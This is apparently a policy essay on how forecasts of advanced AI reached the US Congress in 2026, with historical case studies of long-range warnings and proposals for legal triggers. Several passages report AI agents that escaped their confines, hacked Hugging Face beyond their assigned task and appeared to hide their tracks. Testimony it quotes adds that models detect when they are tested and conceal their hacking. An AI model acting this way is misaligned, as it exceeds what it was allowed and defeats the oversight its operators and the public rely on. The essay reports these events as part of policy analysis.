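In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was so good at breaking into computer systems that only selected customers could use it. That month, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes an anxious meeting but mentions no published forecast or scenario.

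Many members worried about Mythos. Others brought up fake pornographic images of real people, military AI that might refuse to let troops fire, and federal workers who give chatbots sensitive data. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, did not think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, in effect made his own forecast. He had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits and imagined the house on fire in ten years.

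The White House changed course that spring. Platformer reports that officials who had mocked the idea of government review of powerful models before release were now discussing it, and attributes the change to Mythos. The column discloses that the columnist's fiancé works at Anthropic, but the timing supports the explanation. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models. In the New York Times article *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz report that Trump signed an order early that summer creating a voluntary 30-day review. The review did not cover openly released models.

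Vance had described a world without cybersecurity a year earlier, so the danger was not a new idea to the administration. Officials could also test the danger for themselves, which nobody can do with a forecast about 2028. The National Security Agency was already using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

### September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped their confines and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts a large library of AI tools. The agents had coordinated with one another and appeared to hide their tracks. *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story published in Hindustan Times, puts the number of agents in the hundreds, while Kokotajlo told the Senate it was about a thousand. More than 1,300 computer scientists then wrote a letter calling for the industry to slow down and the government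 to step in. The letter deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons.

Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September. He wrote on social media that both companies professed deep concern while speeding towards "superhuman systems that can hack anything". The message spread widely, and on 9 September members of Congress made several proposals. Khanna called for a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called for urgent talks with China. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal each wrote to OpenAI about the hack.

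Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff". He hoped to make progress on a bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar was preparing. It would require developers to test their models with government experts for nuclear and biological dangers. Four days later, the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said lawmakers needed to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026).

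Some people doubted Coxon's motives. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser, shared posts asking whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn of catastrophe and give to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own.

On 10 September, a reporter asked Trump whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that his concern was what would happen if America did not win. That week Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the risk of mass extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Sanger and Volz contrast Trump's answer with Vice President Dick Cheney's "1 percent doctrine" after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which held that the government had to act on even a remote chance of al-Qaeda getting a nuclear weapon. The comparison makes Trump look complacent, but Cheney's doctrine would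 justify almost any precaution.

Trump's view also mattered to officials outside the White House. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials were afraid of getting ahead of the president. He said he had also seen technology executives call Trump to complain about a possible policy, which the administration then changed or dropped. An official could therefore have believed Hubinger's forecast and still not acted on it.

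### Kokotajlo's five minutes

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September to the subcommittee investigating the hack. He gave his date for automated AI research in one sentence and returned to the rogue agents four times.

He used them to make the forecast concrete. If companies automate their research, he said, they will run groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and people will depend on the AI's own explanations to understand what is happening. The agents had known the hack was outside their assigned task, and their scores on alignment tests had looked reasonable. He expected such problems to become harder to notice, because AI systems increasingly realise when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are learning to hack well enough to hide what they have done.

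Kokotajlo made two recommendations, and only the second depends much on his forecast date. First, he wanted far more openness from AI companies, and complained that METR had been able to investigate just one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on site. That complaint would be reasonable even if automated research were 20 years away. Second, he wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to, for example, 10 percent. A senator would need to think the danger was fairly close before asking for a cut that large.

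### After the election

In November 2026, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The day after the election, Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, said the party's first priority should be a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. Trump wrote that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. The two may have meant different things, because Trump's administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general.

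Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee to bring together the Senate's work on AI. Van Hollen supported the idea and spoke of a joint committee. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that other senior senators were less enthusiastic. Ron Wyden wanted to see the details, Bernie Sanders did not immediately endorse the proposal, and Cruz said that taking AI away from existing committees made no sense. Members about to chair a committee have a reason to resist a new one, whatever they think of AI.

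Hickenlooper focused mainly on Congress, complaining that little had happened since Democrats formed a working group on AI three years earlier. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, instead presents the committee as a response to automated AI research, a concern among forecasters, and calls the threat "time-sensitive".

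Most of the investigations Democrats have announced for 2027 concern more immediate matters. The tracker in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) groups them under headings including Nvidia's chips, data centres, government surveillance and Musk's companies. In early December, lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over fears that powerful chips could have reached China.

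Passing a law will be much harder than holding a hearing. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants AI development to slow down, counts 56 Democratic seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House. If every Democrat voted for an AI bill, it would still need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and up to 40 in the House.

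### Incident or forecast

Wiblin thinks that the Hugging Face hack and Coxon's resignation did the most to build support in Congress. The letters of 9 September support his view of the hack, since Hawley and Blumenthal both asked OpenAI about it. The hack, unlike the resignation, can also explain why Representatives Ted Lieu and Bill Foster met Jeffries to discuss a select committee the week before Coxon's warning. They had followed AI closely for years, though, so they may have needed less prompting than most. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, but that was too late to have prompted the proposals.

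The hack had been public for well over a month before most of Congress reacted. The August recess may explain part of the delay. But Sanger and Volz report that until September, many members associated AI mainly with unpopular data centres, and most people in Engagious's August focus groups had not heard of the incident. Coxon seems to have turned the hack into a political issue. Sam Silverman, a policy adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, thought it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher.

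Coxon's warning was also a prediction, though it gave no date, and Hubinger's 10 percent was a forecast in the strict sense, so forecasts as well as events played a part in moving Congress. A better comparison is with Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI for similar reasons in 2024, also an election year, without causing a similar stir on Capitol Hill. AI was far less capable then, and there had been no hack by a swarm of AI agents.

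This comparison covers only two cases, but it suggests that the hack was nearly essential to Congress's reaction. The insiders' warnings probably explain when Congress reacted and why members talked about the end of civilisation instead of computer security. Published timelines may have prepared some members to see the hack as an early sign of something worse, but there is little evidence that they set off the reaction.

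### Whose forecasts lawmakers hear

Politicians in this record mostly quote people who build AI. Khanna repeated Musk's predicted date in 2023, and Clark supplied the one in 2025. At the 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi brought a poster about a plan by OpenAI's chief scientist to build a bunker before releasing AGI. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a one-in-four chance that things go "really, really badly". Even Kokotajlo, who runs an independent group, quoted an OpenAI researcher twice in his five minutes.

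Critics say this lets companies set the agenda. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that investment in these companies depends on the promise of AGI, and that politicians who adopt the goal leave the public to pay for the hype. He cites a survey of 475 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. He also describes a conversation between a journalist and a former White House adviser in which the definition of AGI shifted from AI that does anything a person can do at a computer, but better, to AI that can replace people in demanding jobs, a standard he says a calculator might meet.

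The survey supports less than Salvaggio's title claims. Its questions were about current methods, and a researcher could doubt those but expect a new one to work within a few years. The usual reply to the wider charge is that people without a stake in AI companies have also moved their dates earlier. Sarma and colleagues found this shift in surveys, prediction markets and models, so the reply is a fair answer to the accusation that companies invented the trend. But outside forecasters rely heavily on what companies release or let them see, and the median date in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, 20 years later than Clark's.

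The companies' critics also disagree about what the forecasts are for. Marcus thinks they help the companies raise money, while Sacks has called them "fearmongering" by companies that want regulations to hold back their competitors. Different companies could have different motives, and neither motive would make a forecast false.

The companies' influence is easier to see in the proposed remedies. After telling the House that transformative AI was about 18 months away, Clark said it was too early to decide whether outside testing should be compulsory, because nobody had agreed on the tests. In September 2026, six chief executives signed an agreement with Trump that relied largely on voluntary measures, such as having auditors assess their safety. That week in Congress, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that "the AI policy window is open, for now" and that his company intended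 to use it, which closely fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur. Lawmakers can accept a company's forecast and still take their remedies from others.

### What reached the bills and laws

The most important American laws on advanced AI come from the states, and they do not rely on a date for AGI. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe by its consequences, such as a weapon made with AI's help killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act also requires published safety plans and incident reports.

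SB 53 does address future harms, however. The expert group whose report guided it wanted policy to draw on modelling, testing and historical experience as well as on harms that had already happened. Its members pointed out that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without seeing one explode. That is a prediction about what a technology could do, with no claim about when. Both laws would be worth having even if AGI were decades away, as long as existing models could help with a weapon or a serious cyberattack.

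In Congress, forecasters' terms have spread more widely than their predicted dates. Krishnamoorthi named his proposed bill the AGI Safety Act, and the bill from Sanders and Casar would ban "superintelligent AI". At the 2025 hearing, Beall called automated AI research the "very clear red line" where the danger starts, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, agreed. Seventeen months later, the Center for American Progress used the same idea to argue for a committee. Klobuchar's bill is closer to the state laws, because it concerns weapons that a model might help someone build.

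None of these federal bills has become law. A bill based on AGI would need a settled definition of the term, and according to Salvaggio, even a former White House adviser on AI had trouble keeping to one definition throughout an interview.

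## What happened to earlier long-range warnings outside AI

Governments had dealt with long-range warnings for decades before anyone sent them forecasts of AGI. Five well-known cases concern natural resources, smallpox, pandemic flu, the climate and a fault in how computers handled dates. Each warning reached officials by a different route, and enough time has passed to assess each one in hindsight.

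### The Limits to Growth

In 1972 Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a study for the Club of Rome, a private group worried about the world's future. Their computer model linked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. For example, factories in the model produced more factories but also used up the best ores, so companies had to spend more on mining and had less to invest.

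The arithmetic of steady growth explains much of the result. If a resource would last *s* years at today's rate of use, but use grows at a rate *r* each year, it will last only

ln(*rs* + 1) ÷ *r* years.

*The Limits to Growth* estimated that the world's chromium would last 420 years at a constant rate of use. If use grew by 2.6 percent a year, it would last 95 years, and having five times as much chromium would add only 59 years. The book's full model behaves similarly. In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in how society works, industry runs short of resources and collapses before 2100. With twice the resources, industry grows larger and pollution causes the collapse instead.

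*The Limits to Growth* presented about a dozen model runs, some of which ended in stability. It called the runs predictions "only in the most limited sense of the word" and compared them to knowing that a ball thrown into the air will come down, without knowing exactly where or when. It also left the vertical scales off its graphs. But it said that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". Donella Meadows, who co-wrote the book, later insisted in "Futures Terrible and Terrific" (*Los Angeles Times*, 1989) that it "contained no predictions". That goes too far, because the statement about growth was a conditional forecast with a deadline.

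Readers soon made the warning in *The Limits to Growth* more exact than it was. Lagerfeld (1979), in *A Political Fiction?*, kept the warning's condition but wrote that the book had predicted catastrophe "within as little as 70 years", although *The Limits to Growth* had called the exact timing not meaningful. Others read the book's table of resources as a list of dates when each would run out. The table gave oil 20 years if use kept growing, or 50 if reserves were also five times the known amount. Counted from the book's publication in 1972, those figures became predictions that oil would run out in 1992 or 2022.

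Economists attacked the model's assumptions. Two researchers from the institute Resources for the Future told Congress in 1973 that the model had population, capital and pollution growing exponentially, but technology improving only in steps, if at all. Prices also had little effect in the model. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it and look for substitutes. Allen (1975) concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for RAND, that the modellers generally overstated the case for their model.

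The sequel that the Meadowses and Jørgen Randers published in 1992 was easier to check. The Yale economist William Nordhaus reviewed it in *Lethal Model 2* (1992) and reported that food production per person in the sequel's baseline run peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40 percent over three decades. Actual food production per person kept rising. Nordhaus also found a passage suggesting that industrial output of $350 per person could provide the comforts of Europe, when average income in rich countries was about 58 times that. Dennis Meadows replied that the figure meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that, by that definition, it was still too low by a factor of 11.

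Defenders of the book point to later comparisons with data. The Australian physicist Graham Turner found in 2008, 2012 and 2014 that the world was following the standard run. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) compared data with four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model, and all four fitted closely. One of the two best fits ends in a sharp decline and the other in a moderate one. Branderhorst calls the close fit a testament to the model's accuracy, but also notes that the scenarios differ significantly on several variables only after 2020. Earlier data is therefore very weak evidence that a collapse is coming.

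*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, 2023) fitted the model to data up to 2022 and still got a collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later. This shows what the model implies, but it doesn't test whether growth has limits. Dennis Meadows has said that his team assumed those limits and did not prove them.

*The Limits to Growth* sold millions of copies but had little effect on American law. *The Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000* (Lerner, Fujikura et al., 2016) draws on interviews with eight people from environmental groups, universities and government. Richard Frandsen, for 25 years the lead staff member on the House committee responsible for energy, had never heard of the book until the researchers contacted him. The executive branch had declined to comment on the book at the time, saying it had no global model of its own.

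President Jimmy Carter ordered the government study that became *The Global 2000 Report* in 1977. Thirteen agencies took part, the White House publicity staff worried about bad news before an election, and the summary went through 14 drafts. The report appeared in July 1980, less than four months before Carter lost to Ronald Reagan, whose administration rejected it. One of the officials behind it then founded the World Resources Institute, a think tank that spent years briefing members of Congress. Lerner and colleagues credit the report with helping to inspire the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990, but they interviewed mostly environmentalists, who may have overstated its influence.

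Opponents of *Global 2000* thought it had too much influence. The Heritage Foundation's *Half-Truths and Consequences* blames thinking like the report's for a 1981 farm law that set price supports years ahead, in the belief that world food prices would keep rising. Prices fell, and the supports became very expensive. But members of Congress could have expected high prices because of the 1970s food crisis, without reading any report.

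Congress also asked its Office of Technology Assessment about such models. The office's report, *Global Models, World Futures, and Public Policy* (1982), reviewed five and judged regional food shortages far more likely than a global collapse. It found that agencies already used such models and that the Joint Chiefs of Staff were adapting one. It also found that poor communication with policymakers and a lack of interest in long-term problems limited the models' usefulness as much as technical faults did.

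Representatives Al Gore and Newt Gingrich proposed a law requiring the government to study critical trends and alternative futures. The Heritage Foundation's *Global Foresight Bills* objected that a central source would edit out disagreement and leave the president and Congress unaware of how uncertain the figures were. The bill failed.

### Dark Winter

On 22 and 23 June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the president in *Dark Winter*, a tabletop exercise at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington. A Johns Hopkins University centre designed it with two other organisations. Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself, and real journalists played the press. In the scenario, terrorists release smallpox in shopping centres in three states, and the country has only 12 million doses of vaccine. Within two weeks, 16,000 people are ill in 25 states.

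The size of the disaster depended on how many people each patient infected. The designers assumed ten, based on past winter outbreaks that travellers had started in Europe. If the attack infected 3,000 people and nobody contained it, that rate would produce 3 million new cases in the third round of spread. In a study later that year, modellers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assumed three, which would produce 81,000 new cases in the third round.

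Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, in *Nature* in December 2001, estimated a rate between 3.5 and 6 for a modern population, so critics accused the designers of exaggerating. In the designers' defence, few Americans were still immune, and some real outbreaks had begun at a rate of ten or more. But doctors and health officials normally slow an outbreak once they recognise it, so the rate at the start is a poor guide to the third round. At any of these rates, 12 million doses would have been worryingly few for a country of 285 million.

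Nunn described the exercise to a House subcommittee in July and to a Senate committee on 5 September. The attacks on New York and Washington followed six days later, and then letters containing anthrax killed five people. Randall Larsen, one of the exercise's designers, has said he briefed Vice President Cheney on 20 September. By the end of November the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American, and in 2002 Congress passed a bioterrorism law with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate.

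In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a plan to vaccinate half a million military personnel against smallpox and, in the first civilian stage, about half a million health workers. The civilian programme stalled within six months, with 38,257 people vaccinated, or 8 percent of the target. Several hospitals refused to take part. The vaccine contained a live virus that could harm vulnerable patients, and the CDC received more than 50 reports of heart complications. Health workers had to weigh the vaccine's small but known risk against the risk of an attack, and officials never told them how likely an attack was.

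It is hard to say how much of this was due to *Dark Winter*. The anthrax letters would have frightened Congress anyway, and the administration also feared, wrongly, that Iraq had smallpox. The exercise probably did more to direct attention to smallpox than to create the alarm. No smallpox attack has followed, but that is weak evidence about whether the danger was real. The preparations had an unplanned benefit in 2022, when health officials fought an outbreak of mpox, a related disease, with a newer smallpox vaccine whose development the government had funded.

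### Crimson Contagion

From January to August 2019, the US Department of Health and Human Services ran *Crimson Contagion*, a series of exercises with 12 states and many local and private organisations. In the scenario, about 30 tourists return from China with a new strain of flu, which infects 110 million Americans, puts 7.7 million in hospital and kills 586,000.

The organisers wanted to see how the government would cope with such a pandemic, and did not claim that one was due. The government coped badly. States did not know how to ask for federal help, because the procedures were unclear and differed from place to place. Federal agencies disagreed about who was in charge. The country could not make enough masks, ventilators and medicines, and the health department lacked the money and authority to fix this in a crisis. These findings were about existing institutions, so an official could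 accept them without believing any forecast.

Staff wrote up the findings in a draft report that October, marked not for disclosure. Most of the public learned of it only in March 2020, from the *New York Times*. The White House said it had responded with an executive order to improve flu vaccines and had sought more money for work on pandemic threats, but neither step settled who was in charge or replenished the supply of masks. The national stockpile had handed out most of its respirator masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them.

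The draft came only about three months before the first American case of Covid-19. That was too little time for any government to build mask factories, but enough to agree which agency would lead. Earlier exercises and reviews had exposed similar weaknesses, so officials had in fact had years to prepare. In 2018 the White House had folded its pandemic office into a larger directorate.

The scenario was wrong in some ways as a forecast. The real virus was a coronavirus, and it caused its first large American outbreaks around Seattle and New York. It had killed more than 1.1 million Americans by 2023, about twice the number in the exercise. The findings about federal confusion and missing supplies proved much more accurate than the scenario's details.

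### The climate pathway RCP8.5

Climate modellers need to know how much greenhouse gas to put into their simulations. Before the 2013 and 2014 reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), researchers agreed on four standard pathways. They named each after the extra heating it would cause in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, assumed a large population, slow technical progress and a huge increase in coal use. About nine in ten published scenarios without climate policy had lower emissions.

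This kind of percentile ranks a scenario against other scenarios and is not a probability. The label should still have made clear that RCP8.5 was a high case, much as Scott Alexander's "80th percentile fast scenario" did for *AI 2027*. But RCP8.5 was the only one of the four pathways without policies to cut emissions, so many scientists, journalists and officials called it "business as usual", which most people take to mean the most likely future.

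Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that the emissions scenario RCP8.5 required a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. That was more than some estimates of recoverable coal, they wrote, and actual coal use had levelled off. They wanted researchers to stop presenting the scenario as the likely outcome without further climate policy.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues replied that August in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They wrote that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1 percent of RCP8.5, and judged that pathway the best match up to 2050 under existing and announced policies. Hausfather and Peters answered that the match relied on high estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. As with *The Limits to Growth*, agreement in the early years was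 weak evidence about later ones, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020.

Schwalm and his colleagues had a better argument about uncertainty. Warming soil and thawing permafrost may release more carbon than models allow for, so the world could reach high greenhouse gas concentrations with lower human emissions. That is a good reason to study a severe case, which planners of sea walls and reservoirs need, but it doesn't make the coal assumption likely. In 2021 the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, and recent estimates for current policies put warming in 2100 at around 3°C, compared with more than 4°C for RCP8.5.

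The RCP8.5 pathway strongly influenced official documents. In 2018, the US government's *Fourth National Climate Assessment* relied on it for many of its most striking figures, although it also gave results for a lower pathway. Britain's most detailed national projections that year used only RCP8.5 at first. The Trump White House dismissed the American assessment as based largely on the most extreme scenario, and in May 2025 an executive order on scientific standards cited the use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science. Opponents of climate policy could use a mislabelled scenario to discredit research whose main conclusions did not depend on it.

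### The year 2000 problem

For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many computers would not be able to tell 2000 from 1900. The Canadian engineer Peter de Jager publicised the danger in a 1993 article called "Doomsday 2000" and testified to Congress in 1996. The date of the problem was certain, and any engineer could check for the fault by reading a program's code or setting a test computer's clock forward.

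In 1997 Congress's auditors put the year 2000 computer problem on their list of high-risk subjects, and a House subcommittee graded federal agencies on their progress. In February 1998 President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work and chose John Koskinen, a former budget official, to lead it. A law enacted that October, which the Senate had passed unanimously, encouraged companies to share what they knew about faults and repairs. The federal government spent more than $8 billion, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion.

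Very few computer systems failed because of the Y2K bug. American intelligence agencies lost data from some spy satellites for several hours, and a British hospital's computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Canada had prepared thousands of troops for disorder that never came. Many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax or a way for consultants to make money.

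Sceptics had some evidence from Italy and Russia, which had started late and spent much less but also had few serious failures. Small businesses that had done nothing mostly survived too. If the danger had been as great as the warnings implied, those who prepared less should have suffered more.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because countries that spent little often depended less on computers, and they could use software that American and European companies had already repaired. Tests before 2000 had also let engineers find and repair real faults, including some in payment and benefit systems. These tests are better evidence than the quiet New Year because they show what particular systems would have done without repairs. They justify repairing the systems that a country could not do without, but not the whole $100 billion. For an office printer or a video shop's database, it would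 have been cheaper to wait for a failure and fix it then.

### What the cases have in common

The table compares how each warning changed on its way to government and who was responsible for acting on it.

| Warning | What readers tended to lose | Who owned the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| *The Limits to Growth* | The runs had conditions and no exact dates | Nobody, until Carter ordered a study |
| *Dark Winter* | The number of cases depended on an assumed rate | The health department, after the anthrax letters |
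| *Crimson Contagion* | Little, because few people read it | Agencies that disagreed about who was in charge |
| RCP8.5 | It was a high case | Each agency that wrote a climate assessment |
| Year 2000 problem | The damage depended on nobody making repairs | A presidential council with a fixed deadline |

Caveats got lost in four of the five cases, and the forecasters were partly to blame in at least one. *The Limits to Growth* explained at length that its graphs were not exact predictions, then used the word "certainly". The climate researchers gave their pathway a neutral name, but readers needed a plainer one, and it became known as "business as usual". A caveat is probably more likely to survive in a scenario's title or main number than in a chapter on methods. *AI 2027*, for example, had a year in its title but gave its medians elsewhere.

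When a forecast loses its caveats, other people's errors can also count against it. The biologist Paul Ehrlich used the projections in *The Limits to Growth* to predict the prices of certain resources over a few years. According to Lerner and colleagues, when those predictions failed, the reputations of the book's authors suffered. Someone whose median date for AGI is 2035 could similarly lose credibility if another forecaster predicts it for 2027 and it doesn't arrive.

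The two exercises show that a vivid story can attract attention, but that its influence has limits. *Dark Winter* had famous players and a deliberate attacker, and its organisers wanted Congress to hear about it. *Crimson Contagion* had a death toll of the same order but produced a restricted draft about procedures for requesting supplies. *Dark Winter* also benefited from chance, because the anthrax letter attacks followed within months. Without them, senators might have remembered it only as an interesting two-day exercise. It also led to a vaccination campaign, but most health workers declined the vaccine. *Crimson Contagion* was less dramatic, but it had identified problems that would soon lead to deaths.

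Having someone responsible for following up on a warning seems to have mattered at least as much. The year 2000 problem was tedious, but Koskinen had a list of systems and a deadline, and House members published grades for federal agencies. *Global 2000* had the president's support but lost it after one election, and its ideas survived in Congress mainly because an outside organisation kept promoting them. Officials in 2019 had a recent and specific account of what would go wrong, but no single agency had to report on whether the problems had been fixed.

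### Where AI differs

AI forecasts lack the agreed date, list of faulty lines of code and accepted repair that made the year 2000 problem manageable. Smallpox experts could at least argue from records of real outbreaks, but there are no records of AI systems taking over their own development.

AI companies may also respond to forecasts about AI, whereas a virus doesn't respond to forecasts about it, and many of the best-known AI forecasts come from those companies' current or former staff. The closest parallel among the five cases is the consultants who warned about the year 2000 computer problem and sold repairs, but they were not building what they warned about.

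Governments also have less time to study some AI forecasts. Carter's study took more than three years from his order to publication. When Kokotajlo told senators in September 2026 that AI research had an even chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028, that date was 27 months away. If a government had responded by commissioning a study that took as long as Carter's, it would have received the results after that date. But his forecast can also be checked much sooner than one that runs to 2100.

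These five cases can't show how often long-range warnings are sound or how often governments heed them. This section covers them because people still argue about them, and a warning that came to nothing, or that officials dealt with quietly, is much easier to forget. Other cases would give a different impression. Scientists' warnings about the ozone layer led to an international agreement that has worked, though it took 16 years by Donella Meadows' count. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Even these five are hard to score, because the deadline in *The Limits to Growth* is still more than 40 years away.

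## Ways to use forecasts in lawmaking without relying on one date

Engineers knew exactly when the year 2000 problem would occur, so officials could plan backwards from the date, but nobody can do that for AGI. By April, a law based on Kokotajlo's median date from January 2026 would have been off by a year and a half. Several proposals would let lawmakers use forecasts without relying on a single year.

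### Contingency plans and conditional questions

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for AGI as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. The planners may disagree about how likely the war is, but they plan responses because it is plausible and would be disastrous. An agency might similarly work out what it would do if a leading AI company announced next spring that AI had taken over its research. The agency would learn which powers it lacked, and a committee could draft legislation in advance to grant them.

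Taiwan is easier to plan for than AI, because planners know the geography and can count China's ships. An agency can also prepare for only a few contingencies, so somebody still has to judge which AI futures are plausible enough to include. Forecasts are part of the evidence for that judgment.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a date or probability would change if the government took a particular action. For example, a committee could ask a forecasting panel how likely fully automated AI research is by the end of 2028, with and without the limit on research computing that Kokotajlo proposed to senators. The difference between the two probabilities would be an estimate of the limit's effect.

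The answers can mislead if forecasters consider the circumstances in which Congress would act. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the milestone has an 80 percent chance without the limit and a 60 percent chance with it. If it is slow, the chances are 20 and 10 percent. The limit helps in both cases, but fast progress is more likely to frighten Congress into legislating. Suppose Congress passes the limit in 90 percent of fast futures and 10 percent of slow ones. The milestone then happens in 55 percent of the futures with the limit and 26 percent of those without it, so the limit appears to roughly double the danger.

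Forecasters can avoid this trap by imagining that Congress decides by coin toss. Even then, Congress will either pass the limit or not, so nobody can score the forecast for the option Congress rejects.

### Turning a trigger into law

A trigger is an observable event, agreed in advance, that sets off a policy response or a review. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing several-week software projects on its own, and AI doing more than half of AI research. Either event would be a reason for officials to revisit plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

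People could already disagree about whether the software trigger has been met. METR's tests become unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours, well short of several weeks, but AI can finish some very large programming jobs when the results are easy to check.

Giving the 50 percent trigger legal force would be harder still, because the law would first have to define what the percentage measures. For example, a company might complete 1,000 research tasks in a week, of which 700 would take a person one hour each and 300 would take ten hours each. If AI does 90 percent of the short tasks and 10 percent of the long ones, it has done 66 percent of the research by number of tasks but 25 percent by hours of human work.

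Someone then has to measure AI's share of the tasks. If an outside auditor checked a random sample of 400 tasks from the company's log and found that AI did 52 percent of them, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the true share could be below half. Checking 2,400 tasks would reduce the margin to about two points. The law could require a review whenever the auditor's range includes 50 percent, and reserve costlier measures for when the whole range is above that.

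The law might then require a company that crosses the line to notify a regulator within 15 days and let government testers examine its models. The regulator would report to Congress within 60 days, and Congress would have to vote on whether to limit further automation.

A company could try to avoid all this in several ways. If AI designs and runs an experiment and a researcher approves it with one click, the company could say that the researcher did the work. It could relabel research as product engineering, move it to a foreign subsidiary, or refuse to show its logs because they contain trade secrets. Anthropic removed most of METR's best evidence even in a review it had agreed to. Companies that now advertise how much of their work AI does might report much lower figures once high figures had legal consequences.

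Sarma and colleagues expect companies to hesitate to share such figures, and suggest voluntary commitments or information-sharing agreements that the government helps to arrange. A law with real consequences would probably need more, including penalties for false reports and protection for employees who expose them.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes role-play exercises in which senior German, Dutch and French officials faced a crisis where criminals exploited an AI model that the officials' own government had funded. The officials could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to depend on its developer's account. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it, and they wanted clear triggers in future.

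Sarma and colleagues are warier of "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has crossed many remarkable thresholds, such as passing professional exams, without a dramatic change in policy. People also dispute what a threshold means once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. A trigger that forces officials to decide by a deadline, but lets them choose what to do, would meet most of both groups' concerns.

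The Trump administration has started work on measuring AI's abilities. At a hearing in June 2026, Representative Andy Ogles described a new executive order that told three departments to develop a classified test of AI's hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for early access to new models (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Keeping the test secret makes it harder for companies to train a model to pass it, but also makes the result harder for the public to check. Ogles did not mention a score that would require the government to act.

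The right trigger also depends on the subject. Sarma and colleagues argue that security measures should respond to what a model can do, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. The government can wait for signs of job losses before helping workers, if it has already built the programmes.

### Five stories with ten endings

Publishing several scenarios is another way to keep readers from focusing on one date. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios that differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one developer dominates. Each scenario lists its assumptions and then splits into two endings.

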